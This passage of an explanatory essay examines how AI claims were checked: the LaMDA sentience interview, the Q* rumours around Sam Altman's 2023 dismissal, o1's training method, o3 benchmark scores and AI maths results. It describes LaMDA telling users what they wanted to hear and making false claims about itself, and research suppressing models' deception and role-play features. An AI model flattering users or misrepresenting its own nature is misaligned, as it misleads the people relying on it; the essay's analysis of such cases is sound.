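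On 6 June, Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Just before he lost access to his account, he wrote to an internal mailing list of 200 people under the subject line "LaMDA is sentient", but nobody replied. The Washington Post published its story on 11 June, and Lemoine put a version of the interview on his blog. *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (Kantrowitz, 2022) broke the news of his dismissal on 22 July. In a statement reported in Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic, after he claimed company’s AI system*, Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

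Lemoine's dismissal is not evidence about LaMDA, since a company would punish a leak of product information whether or not the claim was true. It is some evidence that he was sincere. Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's work on ethical AI, told Tiku that she had introduced him to new colleagues as "Google's conscience". But when she read a shortened version of his document, she saw a computer program and not a person.

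### How Lemoine put the interview together

The internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* by Lemoine and an unnamed colleague, ends with a note on how they edited the interview. It combines four conversations Lemoine had with LaMDA on 28 March and five his colleague had on 30 March. They cut the text to a length people would enjoy reading, left out tangents and changed the order of some exchanges. They also reworded some of their own questions, usually where they had joined text from different conversations. They kept LaMDA's answers word for word, but sometimes joined several into one when they had typed "continue" or "go on" to get more.

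Eighteen of the human lines are labeled "edited", including the question that first raises sentience, so a reader can see LaMDA's exact answer to that question but not Lemoine's original wording. The public version, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), has a much shorter introductory note that discloses the joined sessions and the edited prompts, but not the reordering or the missing tangents.

Futurism objected in June 2022 that the public was reading only the highlights of much longer conversations. The objection is stronger than it first appears, because the two editors were selecting from replies that LaMDA had already picked from several candidates, partly for being interesting.

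Lemoine had made the material easy to check inside Google. In his document, he linked to the full conversations, listed the hours at which they would appear in the company's logs, and gave anyone with access to the logs permission to read them. Google publicly disputed what the conversations meant but didn't deny that they had taken place. The claim that LaMDA wrote these sentences is confirmed, though LaMDA didn't write all of them in the published order or in reply to the published questions.

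### Questions that supply the answer

Early in the interview, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA answers "Absolutely" and adds, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." Lemoine was asking whether LaMDA wanted publicity and taking its sentience for granted, so LaMDA could not have denied being sentient without rejecting the premise. Later he tells it that the purpose of the conversation is to convince more engineers that it is a person. A program trained to continue conversations plausibly would naturally continue this one by arguing that it was a person.

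Some of the most quoted passages had less prompting. LaMDA brought up its soul after Lemoine asked what an abstract picture of itself would look like. It described a fear of being turned off when he asked what it was afraid of, although that question also assumes it has fears.

One check is to ask without the suggestion, as Tiku did in early June, when Lemoine let her use the system. She asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It replied that it did not and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said it had assumed she wanted a robot because she had never treated it like a person. When Tiku tried again, following his advice on phrasing, the conversation flowed.

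His explanation may well be right, but it undermines his own evidence. If LaMDA told users what they seemed to want to hear, its claim to be a person is no better evidence than its denial. Suppose that, when a user suggests it is sentient, LaMDA would agree 95% of the time if it were sentient and 90% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, and a reader who initially put the chance of sentience at 1% would still put it below 1.1% after reading the answer. These rates are invented, but Google said that LaMDA tended to follow leading questions and the pattern set by the user.

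Google's researchers had already measured how consistently LaMDA played a role it was given. They opened some conversations with a single greeting in which LaMDA introduced itself as Mount Everest. Thoppilan and colleagues report that raters judged 91% of its later messages consistent with the role. In one example, when asked how old Edmund Hillary was, LaMDA replied that he was 33 when he "first reached the top of me in 1953". It sometimes slipped and referred to the mountain in the third person. The researchers attributed this to LaMDA reverting to what most of its training data contained, "people acting as people (and not as mountains)". If they were right, LaMDA would often talk like a person without being prompted to.

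In June 2022, Janelle Shane ran a funnier version of the experiment with GPT-3. For *Interview with a squirrel*, published on AI Weirdness, she played a reporter interviewing an AI that was secretly a squirrel. GPT-3 generated replies saying that being a squirrel was very exciting and that anyone who doubted it should come and see for themselves. Shane also interviewed it as a tyrannosaurus, a Magic 8 Ball and the Chicago River. She conceded that her questions were leading, but argued that the questions in interviews with supposedly conscious AIs are too. Such models are also trained on many stories about how a conscious AI talks.

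Shane used GPT-3, a different model, and told it outright what to be. The Everest conversations largely avoid these objections because they used LaMDA and needed only one line of prompting. Both comparisons leave open whether LaMDA had feelings, but they show that a system of this kind will write a fluent first-person account of being something it is not, so the account can't establish what the system is.

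The interview also includes some checkable statements, and these don't inspire confidence. LaMDA said that anyone who looked at its programming would find variables that kept track of its emotions. Lemoine replied that LaMDA was largely a huge neural network, and that nobody knew how to find feelings in it. When he remarked that it often described doing things it could not have done, such as being in a classroom, LaMDA said it was trying to empathise.

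### What Lemoine was asking for

Lemoine's memo was more careful than the subject line of his last email. He and his colleague wrote that they couldn't say definitively whether LaMDA was sentient, only that people should take the question seriously. They had noticed that LaMDA's personality could change between conversations, and they asked whether it made more sense to consider each persona separately or the system that produced them all. Lemoine told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it.

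He also said that science could not yet settle the matter "because no accepted scientific definition of 'sentience' exists" (quoted in Theos, 2022). In a post of 11 June, quoted by AI and Faith, he used this argument against Google, saying that its policy towards LaMDA rested on the "faith-based beliefs" of a few senior executives.

He was partly right. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, also appealed to unseen evidence when he told the Washington Post that there was "lots of evidence against" LaMDA's being sentient, since his statement didn't describe any. ForkLog's *Google fired engineer who claimed AI had achieved consciousness* reports that Google later said LaMDA had been through 11 separate reviews, but outsiders can learn little from that number about what the reviewers examined.

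Even without a decisive test, the critics' position was more likely than Lemoine's. They could explain every line of the transcript without supposing that LaMDA felt anything, and its published design gave no special reason to think it did. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) notes that LaMDA used the same basic architecture as GPT-3, a model that Lemoine thought too confused to pass for human.

Colleagues with the same access drew milder conclusions. Agüera y Arcas had rejected Lemoine's claim, even though he had just written in The Economist that he "felt the ground shift" under his feet when he talked to LaMDA, and that it increasingly seemed to him like something intelligent. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such sweeping claims. This was Google's own account, though, and an employee who agreed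 with Lemoine had little to gain by saying so.

For several weeks before he went to the press, Lemoine urged Google to test LaMDA for sentience, and by his account it refused. Harrison Dupré reports this in *Fired Engineer Says He Begged Google to Test Whether Experimental AI Was*, citing Lemoine's interview with The Guardian, and points out that no such tests existed. Lemoine proposed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He argued that intelligence is impossible to fake. But Google had trained LaMDA to imitate human conversation, so a pass would mainly have shown that the training had worked. Even someone who accepted a pass as proof of intelligence could still doubt that LaMDA felt anything.

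In the Guardian interview, Lemoine also said that he had never set out to convince the public that LaMDA was sentient, and that he wanted people to have more say over powerful technology developed in private. Harrison Dupré treats this as a reversal, but it was a smaller one than she suggests, since he had already told Tiku in June that people have a right to shape technology that might significantly affect their lives. He was right that it would affect them, as became clear when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. But nobody needed to see Google's logs to expect that, and many people who thought LaMDA felt nothing expected it too.

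### Bard and the systems Google had not released

In 2023, Lemoine told Futurism that Google had "far more advanced technology" than it had made public, and that it could have released something like its new chatbot, Bard, more than two years earlier. These claims are easier to check because they concern products and dates.

Google confirmed the main part of this. When it opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, described it as running on a "lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA", which more capable models would later replace. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in February that the smaller model needed much less computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). In April, Fortune (2023) reported that he had compared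 Bard to a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars.

The claim about timing is partly confirmed. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021 and described a working version in January 2022, so the technology existed well before ChatGPT. It is harder to say whether it was ready for the public. Lemoine also said that Google had been about to release something in autumn 2022 and held back partly because of safety concerns he had raised, but his word is the only evidence for this.

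Lemoine's account of how LaMDA worked is less well supported. He told Mind Matters that it was "all of Google stitched together with a large language model", including the web index and the route-finding in Google Maps, and that its training never stopped. Thoppilan and colleagues describe one language model with a few outside tools, which Google trained for about 58 days and then adjusted using human ratings. The two accounts may concern different systems, since the paper says its version was not the final one and Lemoine says he used a later one. The claim remains open because Google could still settle it from its records, but all the published evidence is against it.

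Lemoine said the most advanced system he ever tried could handle images and sounds and draw on nearly all of Google's services. He remembered thinking, "You know this thing, this thing's awake," and said Bard was a simplified version of it. Bard's release didn't test his claim about the more advanced system, because the public got a smaller model and Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation. An earlier app, AI Test Kitchen, had offered only a few set demonstrations of LaMDA. So outsiders never ran the system that had impressed Lemoine under the conditions in which he used it, although Bard did let them see how fluent such programs could be.

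In February 2023, he suggested in Newsweek that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot "might be sentient". Fortune (2023) reported in March that he had not tested it and was going by what he had seen online. This suggests that his inside access to LaMDA had not been essential to his conclusion, since he reached much the same one about Bing from screenshots that anyone could read.

### Why the interpretation stayed unsettled

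More access to LaMDA could have shown how often it claimed to be sentient, how easily a user could talk it out of the claim, and what the editors had cut. But people would still have disagreed about whether any pattern of answers could prove that it had feelings. So neither Lemoine's interpretation nor, strictly speaking, Google's flat denial can be tested at present.

Researchers have since looked for better evidence than conversation. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at under 10%, and gave considerably better odds to later systems built around them. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed looking at how a system works instead of what it says about itself. They drew 14 indicators from scientific theories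 of consciousness. For example, one theory holds that consciousness depends on a shared workspace that passes information to many specialised parts of the mind, so they ask whether a system has anything similar. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that was. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny, and the theories it draws on disagree with one another.

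Two studies from 2025 tested models' reports about themselves while controlling some of what was happening inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted a known concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This method improves on Lemoine's interview because the experimenter knows the right answer. But it tests whether a model can report on its own processing, which it might do without feeling anything, and Lindsey did not claim to have found consciousness.

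The other study gives reason to doubt that the squirrel interview settled the matter. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt weakened the internal features of a model that seemed to be associated with deception and role-play. The model's claims of experience became more common, though they should have become rarer if they were only an act. One possible reason is that the model's usual denials are the act. Another is that developers train models to deny having experiences, and weakening those features also weakens the effect of that training. Both experiments require direct access to a model's internal workings, which Google never gave outsiders for LaMDA.

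## Q*, checked by testimony, records and a later product (2023)

Lemoine signed his claim and published his material, but the people behind the next major appeal stayed anonymous and did not publish theirs. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back on 21 November. The next day, reporters published claims from unnamed sources that OpenAI had made a breakthrough called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), that its researchers had warned the board about it, and that the warning had contributed to Altman's dismissal.

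### The remark, the letter and the denials

Altman himself had hinted at a recent advance at a business summit in San Francisco on 16 November. He said that four times in OpenAI's history, most recently in the previous couple of weeks, he had been in the room to see it "push the veil of ignorance back and the frontier of discovery forward". He didn't describe what he had seen. Chief executives often talk like this, and few people would remember the remark if the board had not dismissed him the next day.

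In its announcement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) offered an explanation from two people familiar with the matter. They said that several staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that the researchers believed could threaten humanity. They called the letter and the algorithm key developments before the dismissal, but also said the board had a longer list of grievances. They didn't say what danger the letter described. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who had supposedly written it didn't respond to its questions.

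The Information, a technology news site, published its own report on Q* the same day. It credited the underlying work to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, and said that two colleagues, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, had used it to build a model that could solve math problems it had not seen before. It also reported that a demonstration had circulated inside the company in the preceding weeks and that the pace of the work had alarmed some safety researchers.

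A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two. A week later, two more sources, both familiar with the board's thinking, told The Messenger that no letter had arrived and that it wasn't clear anyone had written one, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

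Counting sources is less useful here than asking what each could have known. People close to the directors should know whether the directors received a letter. Reuters' sources may have been equally close, or they may have heard about the letter from a colleague, and readers couldn't tell which. The story's wording also changed. Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) wrote in an early copy that the researchers "sent" the board a letter, and in a later copy that the researchers "wrote" one. If somebody drafted a letter but never delivered it, Reuters' sources and The Verge's could both have been honest.

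One of Reuters' sources also said that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had acknowledged Q* and the letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson replied that Murati had only told employees what the press was reporting and had not commented on its accuracy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter* thought The Verge's denial relied largely on this statement. If so, the denial was weaker than its headline, because the spokesperson had not denied that a letter existed.

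The story claimed that Q* existed and was an advance, that researchers thought it dangerous, and that it was part of the directors' reason for the dismissal. A later product can test the first claim, the letter itself would be the best evidence for the second, and sworn testimony can test the third.

### What Q* might have been

Altman nearly confirmed that Q* existed. When The Verge asked him about it at the end of November 2023, he declined to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak". He would be unlikely to describe a fabrication that way.

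The reported results were not obviously alarming. Reuters' sources said that Q* could solve math problems at about the level of a grade-school student, and that this made researchers optimistic about its future. But GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, already scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school word problems, by OpenAI's own measurement. If the sources were right about the excitement, the researchers must have been impressed by how Q* got its answers or how fast it was improving, rather than by its score.

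Outsiders tried to work out the method from the name. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, Q*(s, a) is the standard symbol for the total reward a program can expect if it takes action a in situation s and makes the best possible choice at every later step. A program that could calculate this value for each possible next line of a proof could always choose the best one. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival company, offered another guess in a lawsuit he filed in February 2024. His *Complaint* (2024) pointed to A*, a standard algorithm for finding a path through a maze. It argued that language models write their output a piece at a time and can't go back, whereas a path-finding program has to cope with dead ends. Both guesses suggest a system that searches for good steps, but OpenAI has not confirmed either.

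### From Q* to o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The company has never published the full recipe. The general method is well known, though, partly because the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its own version in January 2025. In a simple form it goes like this:

1. The developer starts with a model that can already write text, and gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a numerical answer.
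2. For each problem the model writes out its working and an answer several times, say 16.
3. The program gives each right answer 1 point and each wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write the text of the right attempts, each of which is 0.75 above the average, and less likely to write that of the wrong ones, each 0.25 below it.
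5. The developer repeats this with a very large number of problems.

The model can learn to reason without anyone showing it how. Habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a step or giving up on an approach that isn't working, become more common because the attempts that contain them score better. This also partly solves the problem in Musk's complaint, because although the model still can't delete what it has written, it can write that the last step was wrong and try another.

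OpenAI tested o1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question paper for some of the strongest secondary-school students in the United States. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its technical post on the model, it compared o1 with GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model at the time:

| Model and method | Average score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt per problem | 12% |
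| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer from 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as ranked by a scoring program | 93% |

OpenAI's most publicised comparison, 13% for GPT-4o and 83% for o1, used the 64-attempt method for both models. o1-preview, the version the public could try in September, scored about 45% with one attempt. The full model came out in December, so in September outsiders could check only a weaker form of the headline claim, although even 45% was nearly four times GPT-4o's score.

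DeepSeek provided a more independent check on the method. It trained a model using only rewards of this kind, with no examples of worked reasoning, and reported that the model's AIME score rose from about 16% to 71%. It also published the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power could test it. This established beyond reasonable doubt that the training works, but did not establish that Q* was an early form of it.

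The connection between Q* and o1 depends on two links. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning under the code name Strawberry, and that the project had previously been called Q*. Two of its sources said that earlier that year they had watched what OpenAI staff told them were demonstrations of Q*, answering science and mathematics questions that were too hard for the models then on sale. The link between Strawberry and o1 is firmer because it comes from a named insider. On the day OpenAI released o1, Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind it, posted that the model was also known by a strawberry emoji. In August 2025, TechCrunch published a history of the project, based partly on interviews with OpenAI researchers, that gave the same order of names, from Q* to Strawberry to o1.

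OpenAI's announcement of o1 doesn't mention Q*, so the link between the two still depends on journalists and their sources. Their accounts have been consistent, and the reported focus on mathematics fits o1. But ten months passed between the Q* stories and o1's release, and a project can change its method while keeping the same team. What staff saw in November 2023 may have contained most of what made o1 work, or only an early piece of it.

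The existence of Q* is confirmed, but the claim that it was an important advance is only partly confirmed. Outsiders have verified the advance in o1 and its successors, but they have not verified how much of it was already in the model that supposedly caused the alarm.

### Whether staff thought it was dangerous

No copy of the letter has appeared in public, and nobody has publicly said they wrote or signed it. The most specific evidence for it is still the account of two people whose names and positions readers don't know. Later coverage added little. Hetzner (2023), for example, wrote in Fortune the next morning about a discovery that could threaten the human race, citing the same Reuters report.

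If the letter existed, its writers might have kept quiet because it was a confidential document about an unreleased project, and because OpenAI's exit terms at the time discouraged former staff from criticising the company. But several researchers left OpenAI in 2024 and openly criticised its approach to safety. A letter warning the board of a threat to humanity would have been the strongest point any of them could have raised.

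Some people at OpenAI probably worried about Q*, since the company employed many people because they worried about advanced AI. The Information's report that safety researchers were uneasy is therefore plausible. The claim that researchers warned the board that humanity was at risk is much stronger, and only that claim would make the episode remarkable, but it is unsupported. OpenAI's records or a former employee could still settle the question of the letter.

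The alleged authors' warning can't be tested, because without the letter's text nobody can say which danger they had in mind or by when they expected it. OpenAI rated o1-preview a "medium" risk on its own scale, the highest rating at which its rules allowed release, partly because the model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. That is a real risk, but far short of a threat to humanity, and no such threat followed o1's release. A defender could reply that the letter concerned where the method would lead, and later, much stronger models do rely on the same kind of training.

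### What the directors gave as their reasons

Early statements from OpenAI's leadership cast doubt on the claim about the dismissal. Fortune (2023) reported that, the day after the dismissal, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told employees in a memo that the board had not acted over malfeasance or anything related to the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days while Altman was out, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, a director who had voted for the dismissal, wrote when she resigned at the end of November that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow its work.

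In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him. WilmerHale reported to a special committee of the new board, which had an interest in a result that let him stay. OpenAI didn't publish a full report, so readers can't check the findings against the evidence from the summary alone.

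Toner had the opposite interest. On a podcast in May 2024, she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, according to Fortune (2024). She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Toner and WilmerHale disagreed about how serious his conduct was, but both attributed his firing to his relationship with the board.

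Their agreement is more persuasive than either account alone. By then many people regarded the former directors as inept. If the directors had dismissed Altman because staff had warned them of a dangerous discovery, they would have been the people most likely to say so, because it would have made them look far better. They didn't say so, even when they gave evidence under oath.

### What Sutskever and the others testified

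Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in 2026, produced the best evidence. On 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. As a board member, he had voted to dismiss Altman, and The Information had credited him with the work behind Q*. The published excerpt, *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, covers only a few dozen of the more than 350 pages of testimony, but it deals at length with the dismissal.

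Sutskever said that the independent directors had asked him for a memo, and that he had sent them 52 pages by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against each other. He thought Altman should be dismissed. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

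This explains the timing at least as well as Q* does. Sutskever had already wanted to remove Altman for about a year when the demonstration began to circulate, but his chance of getting the votes had since improved. The letter is also unlikely to have influenced Sutskever in particular, because if The Information was right about his role, he knew more about Q* than almost anyone who could have written to him about it.

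The excerpt doesn't mention Q* or a researchers' letter, though it comes close to the subject twice. One section of the memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had announced in early November 2023, needed to go through an internal safety board. Sutskever complained that Altman had misled Murati about a colleague's opinion on this, not that the model was dangerous. Another section concerned "Jakub", evidently Pachocki, who according to The Information had helped to build Q*. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

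The directors repeated the main points at trial. Toner said they had talked of "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, "so no one single cause" (Fortune, 2026). Tasha McCauley, another former director, spoke of "real doubts" about whether the board could trust what Altman told it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever again said he had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Murati was not on the board, but she had supplied most of the memo's screenshots. In recorded testimony, she said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

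Safety was part of the background. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether the board's oversight was meaningful when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Sutskever had said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes an incident from the winter of 2022 that shows how the concerns about oversight and safety were connected. Altman told the board that a safety panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, but Toner found that the panel had approved only one.

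Safety did play a part in the dismissal, because the directors thought they couldn't trust what Altman told them about it. A promising result in November 2023 may have made that problem feel more urgent, which would be consistent with Toner's statement that there was "no one single cause". But nobody who voted for the dismissal is known to have named Q* as a reason. The evidence so far refutes the claim that a warning about Q* was a key development before the dismissal, although a private influence on one director's thinking would be almost impossible to rule out.

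Testimony is better evidence of why the directors acted than of whether their complaints about Altman were true. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In April 2026 the New Yorker described memos about Altman by Sutskever and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever admitted that much of his memo came from Murati and that he had not checked it with the people it described. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him, he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge was an invitation to investigate further. The same could be said of the Q* letter, which the public knows only at second hand.

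### The lawsuit that repeated the story

Musk's complaint of February 2024 cited Reuters and suggested that Q* might be, or might become, a clear example of AGI. It also alleged "on information and belief" that the board had dismissed Altman partly because OpenAI had achieved AGI. Lawyers use that phrase for claims a client believes but can't personally vouch for. Musk had a good reason to say this, because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. If Q* qualified, he could argue that OpenAI had to make it available for the public's benefit.

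Musk's wording became more cautious when he moved the dispute to federal court. The amended complaint said only that "news reports further suggest" a link between the dismissal and breakthroughs in AGI. In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) said it didn't know which reports Musk meant and denied the rest. That denial is weak evidence because the company's lawyers also denied most of the surrounding paragraphs, many in a single word.

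The lawsuit is more telling, because Musk's side could demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a letter from frightened researchers would have suited its case very well. The reported testimony about the dismissal concerned Altman's honesty and the board's oversight. By the reasoning about silence set out earlier, this should lower a listener's belief in the letter, but not to zero. The two sides exchanged much of their material under a court order that kept it confidential, and lawyers leave useful documents out of a trial for many reasons.

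### A real advance attached to a weak story

o1 could easily look like vindication of everything that the anonymous sources said in 2023. They had described a secret project that was unusually good at mathematics, and within a year OpenAI released one. But o1 is evidence only for the part about technology. If Q* was real, OpenAI would probably have turned it into a product whether or not anyone had written to the board, so as evidence for the letter o1 has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

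The board had given a vague reason for firing Altman, he had boasted of a discovery the day before, and a leaked project with a mysterious name could explain both. 9to5Mac called Reuters' version "a very plausible explanation" while noting The Verge's denial. But a story can explain several puzzling events without being true, and no document supported this one.

The same 9to5Mac article described the concern as probably overblown, which has held up reasonably well as a judgement about the letter. But a reader who went further and dismissed Q* as hype would have missed an early sign of the method behind o1, a method other leading developers were soon using to train their own models.

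## Benchmark scores and proofs from unreleased models, checked by repeating the test

The Q* stories gave outsiders nothing exact to check, but OpenAI's next big announcement included specific scores. On 20 December 2024, three months after the first version of o1 came out, the company previewed a successor called o3 and reported its results on two benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could use o3 until April 2025, but after that, anyone with access to the test problems could run them again.

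### Two sets of scores for o3

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which most people find easy. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the test. FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard problems that the research institute Epoch AI collected from mathematicians, each with an answer a program can check.

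| Benchmark | Version of o3 | Who ran the test | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview | ARC Prize | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Preview | ARC Prize | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Released | ARC Prize | Low effort | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Released | ARC Prize | Medium effort | 53% |
| FrontierMath | Preview | OpenAI | Heavy computing | about 25% |
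| FrontierMath | Released | Epoch AI | Epoch's own set-up | about 10% |

Ordinary differences between the tests could have produced the gaps, so the gaps don't prove that the scores were invented. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and use in products. The preview had also trained on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for practice, which the rules allow but which helps a model on the test.

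The preview also used far more computing. OpenAI said that every setting of the released model used less than the preview had. Going from 6 attempts to 1,024 added about 12 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, and extra attempts can matter even more in mathematics. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem and can recognise a right answer, three independent attempts per problem would raise its score to 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said during the announcement that the 25% came from an aggressive computing setting, though headlines tended to leave this out.

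Epoch also mentioned that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. If the larger set contained the smaller one, this can't explain the whole gap. A model that solved a quarter of the 180 problems, or 45, and failed all the others would still score about 16% on the larger set. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the model version, the computing power or the tools around the model.

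The ARC-AGI-1 scores are confirmed, since ARC Prize measured them itself. The FrontierMath score is unconfirmed, because OpenAI never released the preview model and nobody outside the company has repeated that run. Customers never got the model shown in the December charts, but later releases reached similar scores. Epoch measured GPT-5 at about 25% on FrontierMath in August 2025, and ARC Prize measured GPT-5.2 Pro at about 90% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025.

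OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch disclosed this only on the day of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch held back for independent checks. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems or solutions. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

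A developer that has a test's answers can gain an advantage without training on them, by trying several versions of a model and announcing whichever scores best. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this or trained on the answers. The released model's lower score is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised the answers would probably still have known them in April.

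### The Olympiad gold medal

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Its score of 35 out of 42 was just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had recruited three former medallists to grade the proofs, and they had to agree on every mark. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that its own entry had earned the same score from the contest's official graders, who had not marked OpenAI's.

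OpenAI published the model's proofs, so any good mathematician could mark them again, and no serious error in them has become public. The conditions were harder to check. A post in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), from a forum for users of proof-checking software, noted that the model had no tools or internet access and about as much time as the students, but that nobody knew how much computing power it had used. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a human team would also do better if its leader could submit only the best of six students' answers.

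Results from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on sale at the time, illustrated his point. The model had scored only 13 points in an independent test, but within days Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that it could solve five of the six problems if a program made it repeatedly check and correct its own drafts. The claim that OpenAI's model wrote gold-medal proofs is confirmed, but only OpenAI's records could confirm the conditions under which it wrote them.

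### Ten Erdős problems that already had answers

In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a list of them online. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

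GPT-5 did find solutions, but they were already in published papers, so the claim that it had solved unsolved problems was false. The staff involved admitted the mistake and deleted most of the posts. The check was quick because the model and the papers were already public, so nobody needed access to OpenAI.

At least some of OpenAI's later mathematical claims had substance. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved a better-known Erdős question, the unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that the company said settled two more, together with computer-checked proofs. Complaints then shifted to how OpenAI credited earlier work. One of the August results concerned soficity, a question about infinite groups. The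 mathematician Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that OpenAI's press release had seemed to ignore two recent papers that brought the answer within reach, although the company's own mathematicians had tried to cite them properly.

### How a computer checks a proof

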